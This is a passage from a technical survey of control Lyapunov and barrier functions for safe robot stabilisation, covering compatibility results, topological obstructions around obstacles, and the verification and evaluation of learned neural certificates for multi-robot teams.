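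Choosing a different $V$ would move the conflict but not remove it. For a robot that controls its velocity, a Lyapunov function defined on the whole plane has a non-zero gradient everywhere except at the goal. Its maximum on the closed disc therefore lies on the disc's edge, and at that point both $V$ and $h$ increase outward. The robot can then lower $V$ only by moving into the obstacle. This is true of every smooth $V$ of this kind, including one represented by a neural network.

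Mestres and Cortés (2024) treat the general case in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*. They call a control Lyapunov function and a control barrier function strictly compatible if, at every safe state except the goal, a single input satisfies both functions' conditions with strict inequality. No strictly compatible pair exists if the unsafe region has a bounded piece, such as a disc or a parked car. They also show by counterexample that a system can have both kinds of function without having a strictly compatible pair. Designing the two functions separately and combining them later is therefore risky.

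Strict compatibility guarantees a smooth controller that is both safe and stabilising, provided the input enters the dynamics linearly. With compatibility alone, where the inequalities may hold with equality, such a controller need not exist. These results do not limit the size of the input, so a compatible pair may still conflict once motor limits apply.

### One function for both properties

One way to avoid conflict between the stability and safety conditions is to find a single condition that implies both. Muhammad Romdlony and Bayu Jayawardhana proposed one in 2016. Their control Lyapunov–barrier function $W$, as restated by Mestres and Cortés, is positive on the unsafe region, and at every safe state except the goal, some input makes $W$ decrease. A system that starts where $W \le 0$ and keeps lowering $W$ therefore never enters the unsafe region. The same decrease drives the system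 towards the goal, so a single inequality covers both safety and stability.

Philipp Braun and Christopher Kellett objected in 2017, and again in a published comment in 2020, that these conditions cannot hold unless the safe set meets stringent requirements. One difficulty is that the definition requires $W$ to grow without limit far from the goal, so the set where $W \le 0$ is bounded. In an open field with one obstacle, the safe set extends to infinity, so it can't be the set where $W \le 0$. Mestres and Cortés conclude that no such function exists if the safe set is unbounded or the unsafe region has a bounded piece. The original proposal was meant for obstacle avoidance, where one or the other is usually true.

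Quartz and colleagues (2025) consider a bounded safe set with the goal in its interior. They show that, under mild conditions on the dynamics near the goal, a strictly compatible pair exists exactly when there is a function $W$ such that the safe set is $\{W \le 1\}$, its boundary is $\{W = 1\}$, and some input lowers $W$ at every state except the goal. They require the two conditions to be compatible only on the boundary of the safe set, and elsewhere it is enough that some input lowers $V$.

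One direction follows immediately from setting $V = W$ and $h = 1 - W$ for a given $W$, since any input that lowers $V$ then raises $h$. The proof of the other direction first constructs a controller by choosing, for each state, an input that satisfies both inequalities at nearby states, and then blending these inputs smoothly. The blend also satisfies both inequalities because they are linear in the input, so an average of inputs that satisfy them does too.

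Under this controller every trajectory crosses the boundary of the safe set exactly once, if one also follows it backwards in time. Let $V$ now be a Lyapunov function of the resulting closed loop, and let $b(x)$ be the point where the trajectory through $x$ crosses the boundary. Then

$$W(x) = \frac{V(x)}{V(b(x))}$$

equals 1 on the boundary. Along a trajectory the denominator is constant, so $W$ falls whenever $V$ does. (In some cases the proof also has to smooth $W$ at the goal.)

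Their one-dimensional example applies the formula to the system $\dot x = -x$, with Lyapunov function $V = x^2/2$ and the interval from $-2$ to $1$ as the safe set. Trajectories with $x > 0$ cross the boundary at $1$ and those with $x < 0$ cross it at $-2$, so $W = x^2$ for $x > 0$ and $W = x^2/4$ for $x < 0$. The largest sublevel set of $V$ inside the safe set is the interval from $-1$ to $1$, which leaves out a third of the safe states, while a sublevel set of $W$ covers all of them. $W$ therefore avoids the loss seen in the two-car example, where an ellipse had to fit inside the safe set.

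The theorem also implies that if no single smooth function can certify both stability and safety for a given safe set, every pair of $V$ and $h$ must conflict somewhere on the set's boundary. Tuning the pair cannot remove this conflict.

### Building the function from a pair

The formula for $W$ requires the crossing point of every trajectory, which is rarely available. Wang and Krstić (2026), in *Construction of Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions from CLF–CBF Pairs*, avoid this by combining the values of $V$ and $h$ directly. Their $W$ is defined only inside the safe set and goes to infinity at the boundary, so the safe set may be unbounded. If $V$ and $h$ are compatible inside it, and the barrier condition is $\dot h > -bh$, one choice is

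$$W = V \left(\frac{h(0)}{h}\right)^{c/b} ,$$

where $h(0)$ is the value of $h$ at the goal. Two further conditions apply. $h$ must have an upper limit on the safe set, and the guaranteed decrease of $V$ must exceed $cV$ at every state except the goal.

This works because $\dot W$ has the same sign as $\dot V - \kappa \dot h$, where the weight $\kappa = cV/(bh)$ grows as the system nears the boundary. If an input satisfies both original conditions, $-\kappa\dot h$ is less than $\kappa b h = cV$ and $\dot V$ is below $-cV$, so their sum is negative and $\dot W$ is too.

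The weight $\kappa$ has to grow fast enough near the boundary. Wang and Krstić prove that if it grows only like $1/\sqrt{h}$, then $W$ stays finite along some path to the boundary, so a decreasing $W$ no longer prevents the system from reaching it there. Growth like $1/h$ avoids this.

In one of the paper's examples, the system is $\dot x_1 = x_2^3 + u$ and $\dot x_2 = u$. The safety constraint is $|x_1| \le 1$, and $V = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + \tfrac14 x_2^4$. At the initial state $(0.9, 1.2)$, a controller based on $V$ alone applies an input of about $-0.79$. This lowers $V$, but $x_1$ rises at 0.94 per second and soon passes 1. A controller based on $W = V - \ln(1 - x_1^4)$ applies about $-3.33$ instead, so $x_1$ falls, and the system reaches the goal without leaving the safe set.

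Safety here depends on inputs that grow near the boundary. At $x_1 = 0.99$ with the same $x_2$, the second controller would apply an input of about $-30$. If the motor can't deliver that, the proof no longer holds, as happened with the cars when their brakes were too weak.

### What an obstacle rules out

Compatibility fails around a bounded obstacle because of the shape of the safe set, whichever certificate is used. Suppose a controller is a continuous function of the robot's position and brings the robot safely from every safe start to an asymptotically stable goal. If all the points on a ring of starting positions around the obstacle move for the same length of time, neighbouring points stay close to each other, so the ring never breaks. After long enough, the whole ring lies in a small ball around the goal. But a ring around the obstacle cannot shrink into that ball without touching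 the obstacle, so no such controller exists.

The controller must therefore fail from at least one safe starting state, regardless of its gains or how well a neural network was trained. The argument assumes only that each starting state leads to a single trajectory, which varies continuously with that state. It also holds for robots that control their acceleration, and for drones in three dimensions if a sphere of starting states replaces the ring.

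de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, study what the shape of the safe set implies for safety alone. They use the Euler characteristic, which for a connected flat region is 1 minus the number of holes. If a bounded safe set has a non-zero Euler characteristic, every continuous closed loop that keeps the system inside must have an equilibrium there. A room with one obstacle has an Euler characteristic of zero, so a robot could circle the obstacle forever without stopping. Their theorem by itself therefore doesn't rule out reaching the goal.

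The Poincaré–Hopf theorem, the classical basis for this result, also constrains the other equilibria when the room contains a stable goal. It assigns each isolated equilibrium a number. In the plane, this number is $+1$ for a stable equilibrium and $-1$ for a saddle, which attracts from some directions and repels in others. If the motion points inward along every edge, the numbers add up to the Euler characteristic. With one obstacle the total is zero and the goal contributes $+1$, so at least one more equilibrium must exist. The disc example has a single saddle at $(3, 0)$. The wall creates a stable trap, which adds another $+1$. If the wall's corners are slightly rounded, two saddles therefore appear near its ends.

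This distinguishes the unavoidable part of a failure from the part caused by poor design. A continuous controller whose other equilibria are all of these ordinary kinds has at least one saddle per obstacle, but almost no starting points lead to a saddle. A stable trap that catches everything in front of a wall comes from using straight-line distance as $V$. A function that measures distance along a path around the wall could reduce the trap to a saddle.

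Topology can also prevent any continuous controller from satisfying a barrier condition everywhere, even when the barrier function is valid at every state. In an example by de Sa and Ames, the system is $\dot x = x + u$ in the plane, the input must have length exactly 1, and the safe set is the unit disc. The barrier function $h = 1 - \|x\|^2$ is valid because some input satisfies its condition at every safe state. On the edge of the disc, though, the only safe input is $u = -x$, which points to the centre, and no continuous controller can match these inputs on the edge and keep length 1 throughout the disc. Similarly, for a satellite that can turn about only two of its three axes, no safe set of orientations with a non-zero Euler characteristic has a barrier function that satisfies the condition strictly.

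Even in an empty field, no continuous controller can bring two robots safely to their goals from every safe joint state, because each robot is an obstacle to the other. If robot 2 is held still and robot 1 is placed at every point of a ring around it, the resulting joint states also form a ring, which can't shrink to the joint goal without passing through a collision. Access to the joint state doesn't help, because the argument already allows each robot's input to depend on it. The head-on deadlock of Grover and colleagues is a failure of this unavoidable kind, since a small nudge resolves it. Their three-robot deadlock is a different kind of failure, because a whole region of starting states leads to it. A smooth rule that makes every robot veer to its right would get the two head-on robots past each other, but some other start would then fail.

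### Giving up continuity

A discontinuous controller can send a robot behind the disc around the top if the robot is on or above the axis, and around the bottom if it is below. $W$ can describe this choice only if it is not smooth, for example if it has a crease.

Meng and Liu (2026), in *Characterization of Safe Stabilization and Control Lyapunov–Barrier Functions via Zubov Equation Formulation*, construct such a function from an optimal control problem. Let $\eta(x,u)$ be a running cost that is zero only at the goal with no input and grows without limit near the unsafe region. Let $J(x)$ be the smallest total cost of steering from $x$ to the goal. With a suitable $\eta$, this cost is finite exactly for the states from which some input signal reaches the goal safely. In the simplest version, $W = 1 - \exp(-J)$ turns it into a number below 1 on those states and equal to 1 everywhere else.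 Where $W$ has a gradient, it satisfies

$$\inf_u \big\{ \nabla W^\top (f + gu) + (1 - W)\,\eta(x,u) \big\} = 0 ,$$

a version of an equation that Vladimir Zubov introduced to find regions of attraction. Solving this one equation gives the certificate and the largest region on which both guarantees are possible.

Behind the disc, $J$ is the smaller of the costs of going left and going right. These costs are equal on the axis, where $W$ has a ridge and its gradient does not exist. The generalised decrease condition that Meng and Liu use imposes no requirement at such a ridge, so the conflict at $(3, 0)$ disappears. As in the construction by Wang and Krstić, the growth near the unsafe region must be fast enough. If its integral up to the boundary is finite, $J$ may stay finite there, in which case $W$ no longer marks the edge of the safe region.

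The theory still assumes that, near the boundary of the safe set, a single input can satisfy generalised versions of both conditions. Meng and Liu say that nobody has proved this assumption necessary or found a counterexample. The equation is also hard to solve when the joint state has many dimensions, and they suggest using neural networks.

Because the controller jumps at the axis, a small measurement error near it can reverse the robot's choice of side. A robot that keeps switching sides makes little progress, but it can avoid this by storing its first choice and keeping to it. Two robots that meet head-on also need a shared convention or a message to coordinate their choices, because they still block each other if both steer towards the same side of the track.

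## What changes when the controller and certificate are learned

The proofs so far assume that the controller and its certificate satisfy their inequalities at every relevant state. A neural network trained on finitely many states may satisfy them at those states but violate them in between. If it does, the proofs are still correct but don't apply to the network that runs on the robot.

### Four claims that papers call a guarantee

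Some papers prove a conditional guarantee that the closed loop is stable or safe if a function satisfies certain inequalities. *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Jin and Lavaei, 2018) proves one for decentralised controllers, such as those of aircraft in formation. If the sensitivity of every control input to every observation stays within certain bounds, the energy of the system's response is at most a fixed multiple of the energy of the disturbance. The bounds come from an optimisation program that uses the equations of the whole system. Training can enforce such bounds by shrinking the network's weights whenever it becomes too sensitive. For example, if a three-layer network is eight times too sensitive, halving the weights in every layer corrects it.

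Most theorems have conditions that are harder to enforce. Zhang, Dong and Pan's theorem requires an inequality to hold at every joint state, and the theorem behind SCPO requires exact updates and holds only in expectation.

Other papers rely on a low training loss, which means only that the inequalities hold, or nearly hold, at the sampled states. Kushwaha and Biron warn that a learned Lyapunov function can appear valid at the states the current policy visits but fail elsewhere. A gust of wind can push a drone into states it never visited in training. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, a 2023 survey by Garg, Zhang and colleagues, says that certificate learning provides safety guarantees in theory but not in practice.

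A statistical bound limits the probability that a certificate's inequality fails at a new state, or along a new trajectory, drawn from the same distribution as the samples. The generalisation result for decentralised barrier certificates is such a bound. Formal verification goes further and proves the inequality at every state in a bounded region. The resulting guarantee still depends on an accurate model of the system's motion and on the system staying in that region.

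### A small error everywhere

Suppose that the learned functions miss their inequalities by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state. For a Lyapunov function,

$$\dot V \le -cV + \varepsilon \;\Longrightarrow\; V(t) \le e^{-ct}\,V(0) + \frac{\varepsilon}{c} .$$

Let $c = 2$ per second, $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and let $V$ be a drone's squared distance from its goal in metres. In the long run $V$ is at most 0.15, so the drone ends up within about 39 cm of the goal. It may never settle exactly at the goal, but this much stability is useful for many tasks.

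For a barrier function that starts at or above zero, the same calculation gives the bound that Gadipudi and colleagues use, $h \ge -\varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, $h$ can fall to $-0.15$. If $h$ is the gap between two drones in metres, a negative value means a collision. Defining $h$ as the gap minus 15 cm restores safety, because $h \ge -0.15$ then means that the gap never becomes negative. This requires the drones to start at least 15 cm apart. The error bound must also hold where $h$ is between $-0.15$ and 0, a region that the training data may not cover.

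A uniform error doesn't accumulate as the team grows. If every agent has its own barrier with the same $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, every $h_i$ stays at or above $-0.15$ for any number of agents.

### A large error in a small region

The margin works only if $\varepsilon$ is the largest error anywhere. Suppose a robot controls its velocity in a hall of 500 m², and $h$ is its distance from the nearest wall minus 15 cm. The barrier condition holds exactly except in a patch beside one wall, 50 cm long and 20 cm deep, where the network drives the robot toward the wall at 1 m/s. The average error is tiny because the patch covers only 0.02% of the floor, but a robot that enters the patch crashes within 0.2 seconds.

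At the wall $h = -0.15$, so the condition requires $h$ to rise at 0.3 m/s, but $h$ falls at 1 m/s. The largest error is therefore 1.3, which gives only the bound $h \ge -0.65$. A margin of more than 20 cm would keep robots out of this patch, but a designer would have to know about the patch to choose that margin.

A controller error in a small region can also ruin stability. If the network outputs zero velocity at a point 2 m from the goal, a robot that reaches this point stays there and $V$ remains at 4.

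### Ten thousand samples without a violation

Suppose an engineer fixes the trained networks, then draws 10,000 independent states and finds that the certificate's inequality holds at all of them. With 95% confidence, a new state from the same distribution violates the inequality with probability at most 0.0003. This is because, if the probability of a violation were $p$, all 10,000 states would satisfy the inequality with probability $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.0003.

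A robot visits many states in one run. If the state at each of 1,000 steps follows the sampling distribution, a union bound, which adds the violation probabilities of all the steps, bounds the probability of a violation during the run at 0.3 for one agent. For 100 agents the bound is 30, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 30 million samples without a violation.

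The states the robots visit also rarely follow the sampling distribution. If the engineer samples the floor of the hall uniformly, all 10,000 samples miss the bad patch about 14% of the time. The bound of 0.0003 would still be correct, since the patch has a probability of only 0.0002. But if the patch is beside the only door, every robot may drive through it.

Testing whole runs avoids both problems. If the full team completes 300 independent runs without a collision, the probability of a collision in a run is below 1% with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of agents or how their states depend on one another. This requires just as much data, since 300 runs of 1,000 steps with 100 agents also contain 30 million agent-steps. The result applies only to the team size tested and to starting states drawn from the same distribution.

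### Stability from a finite number of runs

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, derive a probability of stability from $M$ independent runs of $T$ steps each, without equations of motion. The property is mean square stability, in which the expected squared distance from the target goes to zero. Let $c(s)$ be the squared distance, capped at $\bar c$, and let $L$ be a candidate Lyapunov function with $\alpha_1 c \le L \le \alpha_2 c$. The runs pass the test if

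$$\frac{1}{MT}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L(s_{t+1,m}) - L(s_{t,m}) + \alpha_3\,c(s_{t,m})\big] \le -\varepsilon .$$

The theorem also requires the runs to be long enough. With $b_1 = (\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c$ and $b_2 = (2\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\bar c$, the requirement and the resulting probability of stability are

$$T \ge \Big(\frac{b_1}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{1/(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \mathbb{P}(\text{stable}) \ge 1 - \exp\!\Big(-2M\Big(\frac{\varepsilon - 2b_1T^{\gamma-1}}{b_2}\Big)^2\Big).$$

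The theorem assumes that the distribution of states settles to a unique long-run distribution, at a speed described by $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the starting states cover a neighbourhood of the target.

As printed, the test and the length requirement can't both hold. Within each run, all the values of $L$ cancel except the first and last, so the average can't be lower than $-\alpha_2\bar c/T$. Passing the test therefore requires $\varepsilon \le \alpha_2\bar c/T$. But the length requirement means that $\varepsilon \ge (\alpha_2+\alpha_3)\,\bar c/T^{1-\gamma}$, which is larger than $\alpha_2\bar c/T$ for every $T$. The theorem of Yao and colleagues has a related difficulty, since its average decrease could not persist in the long-run distribution.

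The published settings are $\alpha_3 = 0.005$, $\bar c = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, and the construction of $L$ makes $\alpha_2$ at least 0.01. With these values, the runs would need at least 150,000 steps, even with $\gamma$ close to zero, but training used 20 runs of 250 steps. With only 20 runs, the formula would give a probability of stability below one in a billion, even if the runs were infinitely long.

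The experiment used a single simulated cart-pole, which has a four-dimensional state. From the plotted starting positions, the new algorithm brought the cart and pole to the target. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm used for comparison, left the cart away from the target and the pole oscillating. This is evidence that the training objective helps.

The policy as trained can't be mean square stable. It chooses at random among forces of $-10$, 0 and 10 newtons and always gives each some probability, so even a cart at rest on the target gets pushed away again, and the expected squared distance from the target can't go to zero.

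The state in the theorem could be the joint state of a team, since the formula isn't specific to a single robot. Han and colleagues don't test this, and using a joint state would not remove the conflict between the two conditions.

### Barrier functions from samples and a Lipschitz constant

A finite sample can support a claim about every state if the designer knows how much the motion can vary between samples. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman et al., 2025) uses this idea for discrete-time systems. The method assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L_g$ but doesn't need the equations of motion. The constant guarantees that two state-input pairs a distance $d$ apart lead to next states at most $L_g d$ apart.

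The method samples states, records where each one goes in one step, and joins neighbouring samples into triangles, or their counterparts in higher dimensions. The learned function $W$ is linear on each triangle, which makes it equivalent to a common type of neural network called a ReLU network. The safe set is where $W \le 0$, the opposite sign to $h$. At every corner $x$ of triangle $i$, the next state $x^+$ must satisfy

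$$W(x^+) - \gamma_i W(x) + b\,L_g\,c_i < 0 ,$$

where $\gamma_i \ge 0$, $b$ bounds the slope of $W$, and $c_i$ is the diameter of the triangle. Any other point in the triangle is within $c_i$ of each corner, so its next state is within $L_g c_i$ of theirs, and $W$ differs by at most $b L_g c_i$. The last term absorbs this difference, and the condition then holds throughout the triangle.

In one test, $L_g = 4.05$ and the samples are 0.02 apart, so the triangles are about 0.028 across. If $W$ has slope 1, the last term is about 0.115. Halving the spacing would halve the term but require four times as many samples. Because of this term, states on the edge of the safe set must move strictly inside. The set enclosed by one swing of a frictionless pendulum is forward invariant, but its edge states stay on the edge, so the method can't certify it.

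The proof has a gap at the edge of the sampled region. It requires $W$ to be positive wherever the next state would leave the region, but this can be checked only at the samples. Suppose the region is the interval from 0 to 1, the only samples are its two ends, and the next state from each is 1. A constant $W = -1$ passes every check at the samples because its slope is zero and the error term vanishes, but if $L_g$ is 0.2, the midpoint may move to 1.1, outside the region. When all the sampled next states lie inside a convex region, requiring $W \ge 0$ along the region's edge would close the gap.

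Strong and colleagues tested three systems, each with a two-dimensional state. Their algorithm first searches for a function that satisfies the conditions and then enlarges its safe set.

| System | Sampled states | Iterations to a valid function | Iterations to enlarge the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 441 | 34 | 9,966 |
| Nonlinear, no input | 10,201 | 12 | 66 |
| Linear, with input | 441, each with 21 inputs | 10 | 13 |

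One iteration typically took 1 to 110 seconds. For the nonlinear system, the safe set was larger than the one from a simple quadratic Lyapunov function. For the linear system with an input, it came close to the largest possible set.

The approach doesn't extend directly to many agents. Strong and colleagues report that dividing a space into triangles becomes difficult beyond 6 dimensions, and that recent methods reach 17. Two drones with three position and three velocity coordinates each already have a 12-dimensional joint state. With 21 points per dimension, as in the 441-sample grid, covering that state space would need about $7 \times 10^{15}$ samples. The approach might be feasible for two robots in the plane if their relative position and velocity, four numbers in all, fully describe the constraint. A team built from such pairs would still have the leaky corners described earlier.

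### Verifying a trained network

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, a cycle of training and verification. The same cycle produced the string stability certificates.

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that the verifier must prove for a barrier function $B$ and a safe set. $B$ must be negative at every unsafe state, and at every state where $B \ge 0$, some allowed input must satisfy the barrier condition. Proving both shows that a safe input exists, but not that the learned policy chooses it, so the robot still needs a filter that picks such an input or a separate proof about the policy.

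Many verifiers use a network's exact formulas, and the computation grows quickly with the size of the network and the number of state variables. Vertovec and colleagues instead calculate linear upper and lower bounds on $B$ and its gradient over a small region, and combine them with bounds on the dynamics. If the lower bound on the barrier condition is 0.02, for example, every state in the region satisfies it. If the lower bound is $-0.05$, the result is inconclusive because the bound may be loose, so the method splits the region and tries again. They report that this handles larger networks than exact solvers can.

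Tighter bounds reduce the number of times regions must be split. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses bounds on the network's second and higher derivatives. If only the slope is bounded, halving a region's width halves the uncertainty about the function's value. A bound on the second derivative limits the error of a linear approximation, which falls by a factor of four when the width is halved.

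Lyapunov functions pose an extra problem near the equilibrium, where $V$ and $\dot V$ both approach zero and a solver with any numerical tolerance can't confirm their signs. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) addresses this for an iron ball that a magnet holds in the air. A solver verified the Lyapunov conditions over a chosen region, and the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop, all with negative real parts, established stability in a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

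The network's structure can also guarantee some of the certificate's conditions, so they need no check. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), $V$ is positive away from the equilibrium by construction. The paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

In 2023, Garg and colleagues reported that nobody had yet applied neural network verifiers to multi-agent systems. The verified string stability certificates described earlier have since changed that. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, now aim to verify stability and safety together. Each agent interacts with a limited number of its nearest neighbours and must satisfy

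$$\dot V_i \le \sum_j \lambda_{ij} V_j, \qquad \dot h_i \ge \sum_j \mu_{ij} h_j ,$$

where the sums run over the agent itself and its current neighbours. The coefficients for the neighbours are non-negative, and the matrix of all the $\lambda_{ij}$ must have eigenvalues with negative real parts, a version of the small-gain condition. If a neighbour leaves, the first sum loses a non-negative term and the bound becomes tighter, so the stability argument survives.

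The safety argument also has to show that $h_i$ doesn't jump below zero when a neighbour appears, as the GCBF+ argument does. Because the stability claim is global and the controllers are continuous, the topological argument in the previous section implies that the certified safe set can't contain a ring of joint states around a collision.

Zhou and colleagues train networks on small systems, verify those systems, and transfer the networks to larger systems with matching parts. They report simulations of robot teams and vehicle platoons. Verifying one neighbourhood at a time avoids the huge joint state that makes direct verification impractical, but it requires a model of how the agents move and an allowance for the model's errors.

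### What an evaluation should report

For stability, an evaluation should report which starting states it tested, what share of the runs converged, how close to the target they ended and how long they took. It should also report the largest deviation along the way, because a stable system can overshoot. Total reward can't replace these measures because, as Han and colleagues note, a stable system may have a poor return.

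The certified region of attraction should be reported separately from the region suggested by simulation. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a solver to verify a learned estimate of the region. For the magnetically held ball, $V$ decreased over a larger set than the theory certified, which suggests that the true region of attraction is also larger than the certified one. But as with the two cars, only a sublevel set of $V$ inside the set where $V$ decreases counts as certified.

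The basic measure of safety is the share of runs in which any agent violates a constraint. Suppose that in every run of 1,000 steps, one of 100 agents touches an obstacle for a single step. A paper could then report a "safety rate" of 99.999% if it counts agent-steps without a violation, 99% if it counts agents, or 0% if it counts runs.

Results can also worsen as the number of agents grows. Garg and colleagues describe navigation methods that reported 100% safety with few agents but had violation rates above 3% with more (8 in one case, 20 in another). In one of these methods, every agent reached its goal when there were fewer than three, but 1.6% deadlocked when there were ten. Evaluations should therefore report deadlock rates separately from safety violations.

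The tested starting states should include some near the edge of the claimed safe set, because drones that start many metres apart may never come close enough to test the barrier. An evaluation should also say whether a safety filter was running, and give the worst margin over all runs. Two controllers may both complete 300 runs without a collision, one with a smallest gap of 40 cm and the other with 1 cm. If the real drones' motion differs from the simulation enough to reduce these gaps by 15 cm, only the first controller will still avoid a collision.
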